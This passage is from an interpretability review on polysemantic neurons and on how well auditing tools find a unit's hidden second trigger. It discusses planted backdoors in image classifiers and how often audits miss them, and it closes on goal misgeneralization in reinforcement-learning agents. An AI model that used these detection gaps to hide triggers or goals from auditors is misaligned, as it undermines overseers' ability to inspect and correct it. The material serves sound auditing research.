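Here $h_i(x)$ is the earlier unit's activation, and the derivative is how much the neuron's activation changes when $h_i$ changes slightly. PURE divides the images into two clusters by these contributions and treats each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. It can assign a new image to the cluster whose contributions are more similar to that image's.

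One neuron's responses split into lipstick and boars, and another's into hairy dogs and mazes. A third neuron's responses split into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which are closer to two facets of one concept.

Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE with an earlier method that clusters all the activations in the neuron's own layer. They cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and measured similarity with CLIP. PURE's groups were more distinct than the earlier method's, and nearly as distinct as those from DINOv2, an image model they used as an ideal. For one neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, the earlier method exaggerated the differences between images because some also contained boats or aeroplanes. PURE ignores such objects if they don't contribute to the neuron's activation. But the CLIP scores favour groups that look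 different from each other, so PURE would score lower for correctly separating two similar-looking things that the network detects in different ways.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, applies a similar idea to language models. A neuron receives a list of numbers $h$ and multiplies each by a weight in $w$ before adding them up. Foote clusters the products before the addition:

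$$e = h \odot w$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The clustering merges similar groups until the remaining ones are more than a set distance apart, so the number of groups can vary between neurons.

For each neuron in GPT-2 Small, Foote collected up to 100 texts that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation. For one neuron, texts of one kind outnumbered texts of another almost 50 to 1. If that is the true ratio, a random sample of 20 strongly activating texts would include the rarer kind about a third of the time, and a sample of 100 would include it about 86% of the time. Foote took the first 100 texts above the threshold instead of the 100 with the highest activations, which also helps to include weaker responses.

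DUNE, the method that Bağcı and colleagues tested on DINOv2, uses these contributions to divide the unit itself into parts. If an incoming connection matters mainly to one cluster, the part for that cluster gets its whole weight. If it matters about equally to all of them, the parts share the weight equally. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and violins, and its incoming weights are 2 from a dog detector, 3 from a violin detector and 1 from a texture detector that helps with both:

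| | Dog detector | Violin detector | Texture detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog part | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Violin part | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

DUNE's parts always add up to the original unit, so replacing the unit with them doesn't change what the network does. In DINOv2, the coherence of the images that most activate a unit rose from 36.2 for the original neurons to 64.9 for DUNE's parts. The best sparse autoencoder in the comparison reached 56.9 and reduced classification accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%. A panel of three models that judged the images ranked DUNE second of twelve methods.

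DUNE can miss a kind of input even when its reconstruction is exact. Suppose the unit also has a weight of 4 from a boat detector, but no boats appear among the images used for clustering. Neither cluster uses this connection, so DUNE gives each part a weight of 2. The parts still sum exactly to the original unit, but both the dog part and the violin part will respond to boats, which appear in neither part's top examples.

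*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) addresses two practical problems with these methods for image networks by choosing the number of clusters for each neuron automatically and by avoiding rules for tracing contributions that apply only to one architecture. Lee and colleagues use it to compare polysemanticity in convolutional networks and transformers, and to study how polysemanticity forms through distinct computational pathways.

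Grouping by meaning and grouping by cause will give different clusters in two situations. A neuron that detects the word "bank" in both senses can form two clusters by meaning but only one by cause, because the same earlier units can activate it each time. CLIP's spider neuron could form one cluster by meaning but two by cause, because a photograph of a spider and an image of the written word "spider" share a meaning but have little in common as images, so they probably activate the neuron through different earlier units.

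Both answers are valid, since one describes the inputs and the other describes the network. It makes sense for an auditor looking for unexpected triggers to use both groupings and look closely at any group that only one finds. But neither grouping reveals weaker responses that the sample left out.

### Counting too many clusters

PRISM returns five clusters even for a unit that detects one thing. Its similarity score partly guards against overcounting, because the score is high when the descriptions are alike. For one sparse feature, all five descriptions referred to time and differed only in context. But a unit that fires on a punctuation mark could easily get five descriptions of different subjects, because PRISM groups whole excerpts by meaning and the mark appears in texts on many topics.

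A fixed number of clusters can also hide a rare kind of input. Suppose most of a unit's inputs form a single bell-shaped cloud, and a small proportion $p$ of all inputs lies at a distance $D$ from the rest. With two clusters, k-means can either cut the cloud in half or separate the small group. It prefers whichever reduces the squared distances within clusters more. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along the cloud's widest direction, and the small group lies off to one side of that direction, k-means separates it roughly when

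$$p(1-p)D^2 > 0.64\,\sigma^2.$$

K-means can separate two equally common kinds of input if they are 1.6 standard deviations apart. If one kind is 50 times as common as the other, as in Foote's neuron, they must be almost six standard deviations apart. At any smaller distance, k-means would split the common kind in two and leave the rare kind inside one of the halves. Someone could then correctly conclude that the unit has two response clusters but misidentify them.

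Using more clusters makes this less likely but creates more artificial divisions. DUNE's clustering algorithm leaves out isolated points, so it avoids some artificial clusters but may discard a rare kind of input as noise. A cluster count is more convincing if it exceeds what the same procedure finds in data with no real groups. The rotated data that Gupta and Kumar used can't provide this comparison.

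Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often one source of overcounting occurs. They tested whether neurons that seem to respond to unrelated concepts are often responding to the same word with different meanings. They took 407 such words from a collection of texts in which people had marked each word's sense, and compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

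| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both financial | "bank" (financial) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

For each pair, they measured how similar the activations of a layer's neurons were at the two words. Sharing only a word produced more similarity than sharing only a meaning in all nine models they tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. To express the size of this difference, they divided it by the difference between the most similar and least similar conditions:

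$$R_{\mathrm{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word only}} - M_{\text{same sense only}}}{M_{\text{both same}} - M_{\text{both different}}}$$

In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the similarity was 0.117 for the same word used in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms, so $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ was 0.45. In GPT-2, $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, which suggests that later layers depend less on the word itself and more on its meaning.

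Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated such a neuron, both inputs contained the same word. They chose the inputs because they contained ambiguous words, so this figure is not an estimate for ordinary text. When they corrected for neurons that detect particular words, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2 changed category, and about 10% did on average across layers. They consider this a conservative estimate, but it suggests that most of the flagged neurons aren't just detecting a word.

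### Whether sparse features solve the problem

Sparse autoencoders should reduce the need for several descriptions, because each sparse feature is supposed to respond to one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that the images that activate a sparse feature in CLIP resemble each other more than those that activate an ordinary neuron. But the paper's measure gives more weight to images with higher activations, so it could miss a rare or weak second cluster. If a second kind of image has 2% of the total weight, pairs that mix the two kinds have only about 4% of the weight across all pairs.

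*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse features with the original units of language models. For each class of input, such as nouns or verbs, the researchers picked the 80 units with the highest average activation, then counted how many were in the top 80 for every class. In Gemma-2-2B, about 38% of the top units were common to all four parts of speech. The share was about 18% for an autoencoder with about 16,000 sparse features, and lower still for one with about 65,000.

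They also measured how well a unit's activations distinguish between $k$ classes. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activations on class $i$, $M$ the average of these distributions, and $H$ the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\left(H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)\right)}.$$

It is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every class and 1 if its activations on different classes never overlap. The average rose on all five datasets:

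| Dataset | Original units | 16,000 sparse features | 65,000 sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Names of people, places and other entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

This is good evidence that sparse features separate labelled classes better, but some of the increase may come from the scoring method. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score if all its activations come from one class, so a sparse feature that fires on only one text in the dataset gets a perfect score. Larger autoencoders tend to have more features that fire rarely.

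A unit with high separability can also respond to more than one thing. If its activation is always near 8 for sports and near 4 for business, the score will be close to 1, even if both values are far above its activation on other text. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that such a unit could still count as monosemantic, because its activation reveals which concept is present. This argument is reasonable for someone who knows about both concepts, but it doesn't help someone who has only seen the sports texts.

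The improvement has practical value. When the researchers suppressed a concept by reducing only the activations typical of it, their new method was more precise with sparse features than with original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole units to zero instead, sparse features did better in only 19 of 40. If each sparse feature represented a single concept, one would expect zeroing it to work well too.

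Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the sparse features active on the ambiguous words they tested blend two senses of a word, meaning that their average activations for the two senses differ by less than half a standard deviation. Increasing the size of a GPT-2 autoencoder from 32,000 to 128,000 features barely changed the proportion. Fereidouni and colleagues found that larger autoencoders did better, but at separating nouns from verbs, which is a different task from separating two meanings of one noun.

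These features don't necessarily mix unrelated concepts, since a feature that detects the word "bank" would count as blending senses. Other features may not distinguish much between inputs. Feature 5132 in GPT-2 responded similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fired on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes the form of words, but a feature that fires this often can't identify any particular word. In either case, its automatically written description, which was about intensifying adjectives and adverbs for sound or scale, is clearly wrong.

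### How a score can hide a missed cluster

If a description leaves out one of a unit's response clusters, a good score should fall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 ways of scoring descriptions behave like this. Most of them compare two lists: which inputs fit the description, and how strongly each input activates the unit. Two basic scores are

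$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and activate the unit}}{\text{inputs that fit}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and activate the unit}}{\text{inputs that activate the unit}}$$

where "activate" means that the activation is above some cut-off.

Suppose a unit responds equally often to dogs and to cars, and its description is "dogs". Every dog activates the unit, so precision is 1. Only half of the inputs that activate it are dogs, so recall is 0.5. A description that is too broad has high recall but low precision. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to pets but has the description "animal". In a set of animal pictures where half are pets, that description has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

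The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Both descriptions score 0.67. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic explanations of sparse features tend to be too broad and also fail to account for polysemanticity, so a useful score needs to detect both problems.

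Oikarinen and colleagues started with correct descriptions and damaged them in two ways. In the missing-labels test, they randomly removed half of the inputs that the description covers. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of inputs it covers by adding random ones. They ran both tests on real units in image and language models and on idealized units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in each test. These are the results for real units:

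| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| AUC, in the form that PRISM uses | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |

Recall fails because it never penalizes a description for being too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that perhaps the most common kind of evaluation, in which people see a unit's top examples and judge whether the description fits them, measures only recall.

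PRISM's two measures of accuracy fail the missing-labels test, the one that corresponds to a missed cluster. Suppose a unit responds only to A and B, equally strongly, and each makes up 1% of texts. Texts written to fit the description "A" will activate the unit more than 98% of the control texts do, and about as much as the rest, so the AUC is about 0.99. The complete description, "A or B", gets the same AUC. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that any score based on newly generated inputs has this weakness, because it tests inputs that fit the description but doesn't check what else activates the unit.

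Many studies of language models, including OpenAI's 2023 work on automatic neuron descriptions, calculate the correlation on a mixture of top examples and random inputs because labelling a whole dataset is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Scores from such a mixture often don't show that a description is too broad. If a unit is active on 0.2% of inputs and the description covers those plus an equal number of others, the 25 random inputs will include one of the others only about 5% of the time, and otherwise the score doesn't change.

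The same sampling can miss a weaker cluster. In the earlier example, with activations around 8 for A and 6 for B, there is a nearly 60% chance that none of the 50 inputs is of kind B. In that case, the descriptions "A" and "A or B" get the same score.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each scoring method could pick out the correct description for units whose function they considered known, such as the class scores of image classifiers. Correlation on all inputs did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on top and random inputs reached 0.66. The "reel" unit's apparent response to fish casts doubt on the test's assumption that a class score responds only to its class.

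Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that they remove labels at random, so some of the missing inputs are usually among the most strongly activating ones. A real missed cluster may lie entirely at lower activations, and whether the F1 score detects it then depends on the cut-off. These are the F1 scores for the same example:

| Description | Cut-off at the top 0.5% | Cut-off at an activation of 5 |
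|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| A or B | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The complete description scores much better with the lower cut-off. With the higher one, the description that leaves out B scores better, because most inputs of kind B then count as inactive.

Omitting a rare kind of input from a unit's description barely lowers the F1 score. If that kind makes up 2% of the inputs that activate the unit, the description can still have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.99.

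## Experiments in which the second trigger is known in advance

Nobody has a complete list of what a real neuron responds to, so no score can prove that its description leaves nothing out. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a second response cluster themselves and checking whether a method finds it. Usually they train a network to give a particular wrong output whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. Security researchers call such a planted link a trojan or a backdoor. (Others have planted whole objectives in language models for auditors to find.)

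Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained an image classifier to label photographs that contain a fork as cicadas. The cicada score then responded to both cicadas and forks, which made it a polysemantic unit by design. The researchers could therefore test whether someone who inspected the unit would discover that it also responded to forks.

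### Twelve trojans in one image classifier

The classifier was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and the researchers planted 12 trojans in it:

| Kind of trigger | Trigger and resulting class | How often it works |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the image | Smiley face → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98% |
| The style of the whole image | Jaguar fur → vizsla; elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82–100% |
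| An object that is naturally in the scene | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; doughnut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

Some of these triggers work only with a particular class. The green star makes the network label an image of a wallet as an orangutan, but the network also learned to ignore the star in images of other classes.

The natural objects are the most realistic triggers but also the weakest. A fork changes the network's answer to "cicada" less than a third of the time, though it may raise the cicada score more often.

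Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. This was an easy version of the task because the images already contained the trigger. On 100 images with a planted patch, they measured how well each method's map matched the patch's true position. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

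Even a perfect attribution method can only explain an image that somebody already has, so the researchers also tested nine methods that generate pictures from scratch or assemble them from pieces of photographs. Four of these were versions of activation maximization. Most of the others produce a patch that makes the network misclassify whatever image it appears in. For each trojan, each method produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective.

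They then showed the pictures to 1,000 people, with 100 people for each method and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, people had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method got them above 50% on average. If people either recognized a trigger or guessed at random, 50% correct answers would mean that they recognized only

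$$\frac{0.5 - 0.125}{1 - 0.125} \approx 43\%$$

of the triggers. Someone auditing a real model would not have a list of eight options that included the right answer. Pictures from all nine methods together gave the best result, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The results depended heavily on how the search represented its picture. Activation maximization of the class score was among the best methods when the search adjusted a small network that draws the picture, and among the worst when it adjusted a mixture of waves of different frequencies, even though the unit and the goal were the same. A failure to find the forks may therefore be due to the search and be weak evidence about the unit.

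No method recovered the style triggers. These triggers worked almost every time, so a weak association can't explain the failure. Several methods draw only a small patch, which is a poor way to show a style that covers the whole image, but the methods that fill the whole image also failed.

Visualizing inner neurons worked less well than visualizing the class score. To choose the neurons, Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of one neuron at a time in the second-to-last layer and measured how much this raised the class score on ordinary images. They then visualized the ten neurons with the largest effect. They suggest that networks recognize a trigger through a combination of neurons, and that many of the chosen neurons had little to do with it. The selection method probably contributed to this, because a neuron that responds only to the trigger has an activation of zero on images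 without it. Doubling zero changes nothing, so the method would tend to pass over the neurons that mattered.

### Searching for what doesn't belong in the class

A competition in 2024 invited other researchers to do better on the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, put the best earlier result at 49% and report that one entry, by Yun and others, beat it. Style triggers remained out of reach. Entrants could also try to identify four further triggers that the organizers had kept secret, using any method they liked. Five entries submitted guesses:

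| Class | Secret trigger | How often it works | Correct entries | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 24% | 5 of 5 | none |
| Drum | Carrot | 32% | 3 of 5 | barrel, basket |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 18% | 4 of 5 | white dog |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 40% | 3 of 5 | boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

These results are much better than the survey's, and they came from experts who had no list of options. The chair was the weakest trigger but not the hardest to find.

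Some of the guesses counted as wrong may describe the network correctly. Boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags, so training could easily have made the class score respond to them, as it apparently made the "reel" unit respond to fish. The competition counted this guess as wrong because boxing gloves were not a planted trigger.

The entries differed mainly in how they avoided reproducing the class's normal features. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximizing the class score tended to produce the strong features the network had learned from ordinary training and to obscure subtler ones such as trojans. They changed the objective and rewarded the pictures for differing from each other, but their results still showed the problem. Moore and colleagues penalized pictures for resembling the class, so that a search on the cicada score would not just return a cicada. Yun's team did the same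 and also compared the trojaned network's predictions with a normal network's.

Nicolson used words instead of pictures. A language model listed words related to the ImageNet classes, and Nicolson's method turned each word into a direction in the classifier's activation space. The method then measured how much the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. Many words raise the score for reasons unrelated to the trojan, so the method ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than a normal network was.

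Only Yun's team and Nicolson identified all four secret triggers, and both compared the trojaned network with a normal one. An auditor rarely has a copy of the model that lacks the unwanted response. If fish raise the "reel" score because of the training photographs, they will probably do so in any network trained on those photographs, so comparing two such networks will not reveal this effect.

Filtering out the expected response can also discard the trigger. SNAFUE, one of the nine methods from 2023, searches a large collection of ordinary image patches for ones that can change the network's answer. To avoid returning pictures of the target class, it drops any patch for which the network ranks that class among its ten most likely answers. For the cicada class, this removes cicadas, but it could also remove forks, because the trojaned network sometimes classifies a fork as a cicada. This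 filter may be part of the reason the entry that used SNAFUE found only one of the four secret triggers.

### Telling an altered network from a normal one

Before looking for a trigger, an auditor might want to know whether the network is unusual at all. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether auditors' tools could show this, using 24 altered versions of ResNet-50 and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seed. They call this "counterauditing", because it plants faults to check whether the auditor's tools detect them.

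They used four attribution methods and one form of activation maximization called a caricature. To make a caricature of a photograph, a search looks for a picture that pushes a layer's activations as far as possible in the direction in which the photograph pushes them. For each photograph and method, they calculated an anomaly score:

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance between the altered network's picture and the normal ones}}{\text{average distance among the normal networks' pictures}}$$

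A method detected a network if its score, averaged over 50 ordinary photographs, was higher than that of every normal network. These are the numbers of networks that each method detected:

| Alteration | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy, restyled or adversarial images | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
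| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on some training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the alterations in the top row also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary test images, so an accuracy check would have caught them. The backdoors and printed numbers each gave class scores a second response cluster, and no method detected all ten networks altered in these two ways.

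Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the pictures could identify the inputs on which an altered network misbehaves. For the backdoors, integrated gradients scored 94–99% at separating images with the trigger from others, where guessing would score 50%. But from ordinary photographs, it had detected only one of the six backdoored networks, while caricatures had detected all six. In most layers, though, caricatures were poor at picking out the images with the trigger. An auditor could therefore learn that a network is unusual without learning which inputs make it misbehave. Since the 50 photographs were ordinary test images, the caricatures may have detected a side effect of the different training rather than the second cluster itself.

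The near-perfect scores for attribution methods seem to contradict the comparison with the edge detector because the tasks were different. Denain and Steinhardt tested whether a map looked unlike the maps from normal networks, while Casper and colleagues tested whether the map covered the patch. When a trigger appears, a map can change a great deal without clearly marking the trigger.

### Artificial units that respond to two concepts

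Researchers can also write a function that behaves like a unit, instead of altering a network. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of more than 2,000 such functions, most of which operate on numbers or strings of letters. Another 200 take a word and return a number near 1 if the word relates to a chosen concept, and near 0 otherwise. Sixty of these respond to either of two concepts, such as "winter sports or plants and botany".

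The task is to describe a function after seeing its output on various words. In three separate conditions, GPT-4 chose all the words itself, received the outputs for ten words people had supplied (two related to the function and eight unrelated), or started with those ten and then ran its own experiments. Its instructions included a warning that a function might respond to more than one concept.

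A second language model then scored each description in ten multiple-choice questions. In each question it saw the description and three words, and picked the word that the function would respond to. These are the average proportions of correct picks for all 200 concept functions, where guessing would give 0.33:

| Model | Chose its own words | Read ten supplied words | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
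| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

GPT-4's own experiments added nothing once it had the supplied words. Without those words, it tended to start with common ones such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds only to spiders or to the *New York Times*. An auditor who has to guess a unit's triggers faces the same difficulty.

Schwettmann and colleagues report that compound functions were usually harder to describe than simple ones. But their test would still pass a description that named only one of two concepts. Suppose the function responds to winter sports and plants, the description mentions only winter sports, and each concept supplies five of the ten test words. The scoring model gets the five winter sports words right and has to guess on the five plant words, so the expected score is

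$$\frac{5 + 5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{10} \approx 0.67.$$

The score can't fall below 0.5, and anything above 0.33 counts as a success on the benchmark. An average of 0.67 over many two-concept functions would also be ambiguous, because it could mean either that every description names one concept or that half are complete and half are useless.

The test has one advantage over scores such as PRISM's. Its words come from what the function responds to, not from the description, so an omission lowers the score, though too little to count as a failure. This happened with the benchmark's functions that have exceptions, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. GPT-4 almost never found the exception, but these functions scored slightly higher than the same functions without exceptions.

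### Newer agents

GPT-4's scores are now out of date, but a stronger model would benefit from the same leniency. Later agents have worked on different tests, so it is hard to measure progress on two-concept units directly.

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, gave a vision-capable version of GPT-4 tools to find, generate and edit images. They tested it on 85 artificial image neurons, some of which respond to either of two things, such as trains or musical instruments. Human judges preferred the agent's descriptions to those of an older system, which reads only top examples, in 73% of comparisons, and to human experts' descriptions in 53%. But the judges only chose the better of two descriptions, so one that mentioned only trains could win if the other was worse. The researchers also generated images from each description and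 measured how strongly the images activated the neuron, but a description would not score lower for leaving out the instruments. They warn that the agent still needs human supervision because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent agent that tests its own conclusions. The researchers built 130 image detectors, each with a hidden condition. For example, a bird detector might give its full score only to birds on a beach. When the agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 3.5, reaches a description, it generates some images that should score high and others that should score low. If the two groups' average scores are too close, it starts another round. Its descriptions generally improved from round to round, and it beat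 agents that skipped this step.

The images that should score low can reveal a second trigger. If the detector also responds fully to birds in snow, a snowy picture in that group will score unexpectedly high. But the agent compares group averages, and one snowy picture in 20 would barely change the average.

Li and colleagues also used the agent on models with nothing planted in them. The agent found that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

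Letting an agent design its own experiments does not always improve its explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to explain parts of language models that human researchers had already explained in six earlier analyses. An agent that designed its own experiments, using an average of 14 tool calls for each part, did about as well as the same model reading a fixed set of results once.

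Haklay and colleagues also found signs that Claude had memorized the published answer to at least one of the tasks. The published answers were sometimes incomplete, too. For example, researchers had named one component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 varied texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Planted triggers avoid both problems, provided the answers stay secret and nothing else about the unit matters.

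### People who predict a unit's activation

Another way to use a known answer is to ask people to predict how strongly a unit will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, the experiment with easy pairs of photographs that Geirhos and colleagues discuss. People picked the right photograph 82% of the time after seeing synthetic pictures and 92% after seeing photographs.

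In a follow-up with 23 people, accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Units that respond to several kinds of input may account for some of this gain, because one photograph can show only one kind. But more photographs also make it clearer which part of each one matters, so the gain doesn't measure how common such units are. The researchers noticed that the hardest units seemed to have more varied example images, among other difficulties.

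In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made the task harder. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a different square covered. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. They were right about 60% of the time with no example pictures, 67–68% with synthetic ones and 66–67% with photographs or a mix of the two. Synthetic pictures gave no clear advantage over photographs, although they are supposed to isolate what causes a unit's response.

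In both experiments, the strongly activating test photographs came from the top of the unit's activation range, as the examples did. A participant could therefore answer every question correctly without suspecting a second cluster at lower activations. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that extreme images may leave out features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation.

A better test for missed clusters would show people a unit's top examples and then ask them about photographs from the middle of its activation range. If researchers had planted a trigger, they could also ask people directly whether the unit responds to it.

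### Are natural second clusters easier or harder to find?

Casper and colleagues point out that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real problems may be much harder to find. They also used SNAFUE to search for ordinary image patches that would make a normal network mistake pictures of clothing for traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine. Only one of 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the images, while the planted patches worked on 92–98%.

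Patches worked more often between similar classes. For about 19% of 5,000 such pairs, the best patch worked at least half the time. A picture of a cat could make the network classify an envelope as a carton, and a red car could make it classify another image as a fiddler crab. Nobody planted these responses. The response to the cat probably comes from a bias in the training photographs, while the response to the car seems to come from how the network represents colour and shape.

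Natural second clusters are also easier to find than trojan triggers in some ways. They often come from things that appear together in the training data, like fish and fishing reels, so someone looking through that data might notice them. Trojan triggers are usually rare or absent in ordinary test images. But a search that penalizes pictures for resembling the class misses natural clusters that are closely related to it.

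The experiments give people information that an auditor wouldn't have. In the 2023 survey, every class had a planted trigger, and the right answer was always among the eight options. The survey therefore measured how often people miss a trigger, but not how often they would see one in a normal class. Denain and Steinhardt's method allows a rough estimate of false alarms. A new normal network would score higher than all 12 others about one time in 13 by chance. That may be acceptable for a single network, but an auditor who checked 1,000 normal units with a similar rule would get about 77 false alarms.

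## Has an agent learned the goal, or something that goes with it?

Unlike researchers who plant a trigger, people who train an ordinary agent don't know what a unit ought to respond to. They know only what they rewarded. Suppose a network learned to play a video game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if reward follows them, and the reward came from collecting coins. An auditor finds a unit that is highly active whenever a coin is on the screen. The auditor takes it for the agent's goal concept, its internal representation of what it is meant to bring about, and concludes that the agent has learned to go after coins.

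That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The unit's activation is high when a coin is present.
2. Nothing else raises it.
3. Both of these remain true on inputs unlike the training data.
4. The unit affects what the agent does.
5. The agent's actions tend to bring about what the unit represents.

If a unit has a hidden response cluster, inputs other than the known ones also raise its activation. If those inputs never occur in training, the problem appears only after training.

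The other premises can fail even if the unit responds to nothing but coins. The unit may not respond to coins against an unfamiliar background. It may also have no effect on the agent's actions. Barez and colleagues list this among the classic pitfalls of the field, warning that a feature with a clear human meaning need not play any causal role. Or the agent may use the unit for something other than getting coins. For example, an agent can use a lava detector to avoid lava, and it could use a coin detector only to find the end of a level.

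Even if all five premises hold, they show only that the agent pursues coins. It may also pursue other things.

### When two things always appear together

In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Write $c = 1$ if a coin is in view and $w = 1$ if the end wall is, and 0 otherwise. If the two always appear together, all of these units behave identically in training:

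| Unit responds to | Coin beside the wall | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin, $u = c$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The wall, $u = w$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half of each, $u = (c + w)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only both together | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For every unit in the table, the top examples show a coin beside a wall. The unit that responds to either a coin or a wall has two response clusters, but they look like a single cluster because every training image that contains one also contains the other. Training also doesn't favor one of these units over another, since they all lead to the same actions and rewards.

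Observing the agent for longer doesn't help. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat an agent's goal as something to infer from its trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions it goes through. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two possible goals are

$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{wall} \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid \text{coin})}{p(\tau \mid \text{wall})} \times \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{wall})}.$$

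If the coin is always at the wall, an agent that seeks the coin takes the same path as one that seeks the wall. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the odds don't change. Which goal the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour a goal over the intended one if it depends on simpler features or the agent achieves it more often.

Sparse autoencoders can make it harder to tell the goal from something that goes with it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few features merges properties that tend to occur together, because capturing several of them imperfectly reduces its reconstruction error more than capturing one perfectly. In the paper's small example, an autoencoder with enough features separated the properties despite the correlation. But if the coin and the wall always appeared together, even a large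 autoencoder would have no data it could use to separate them.

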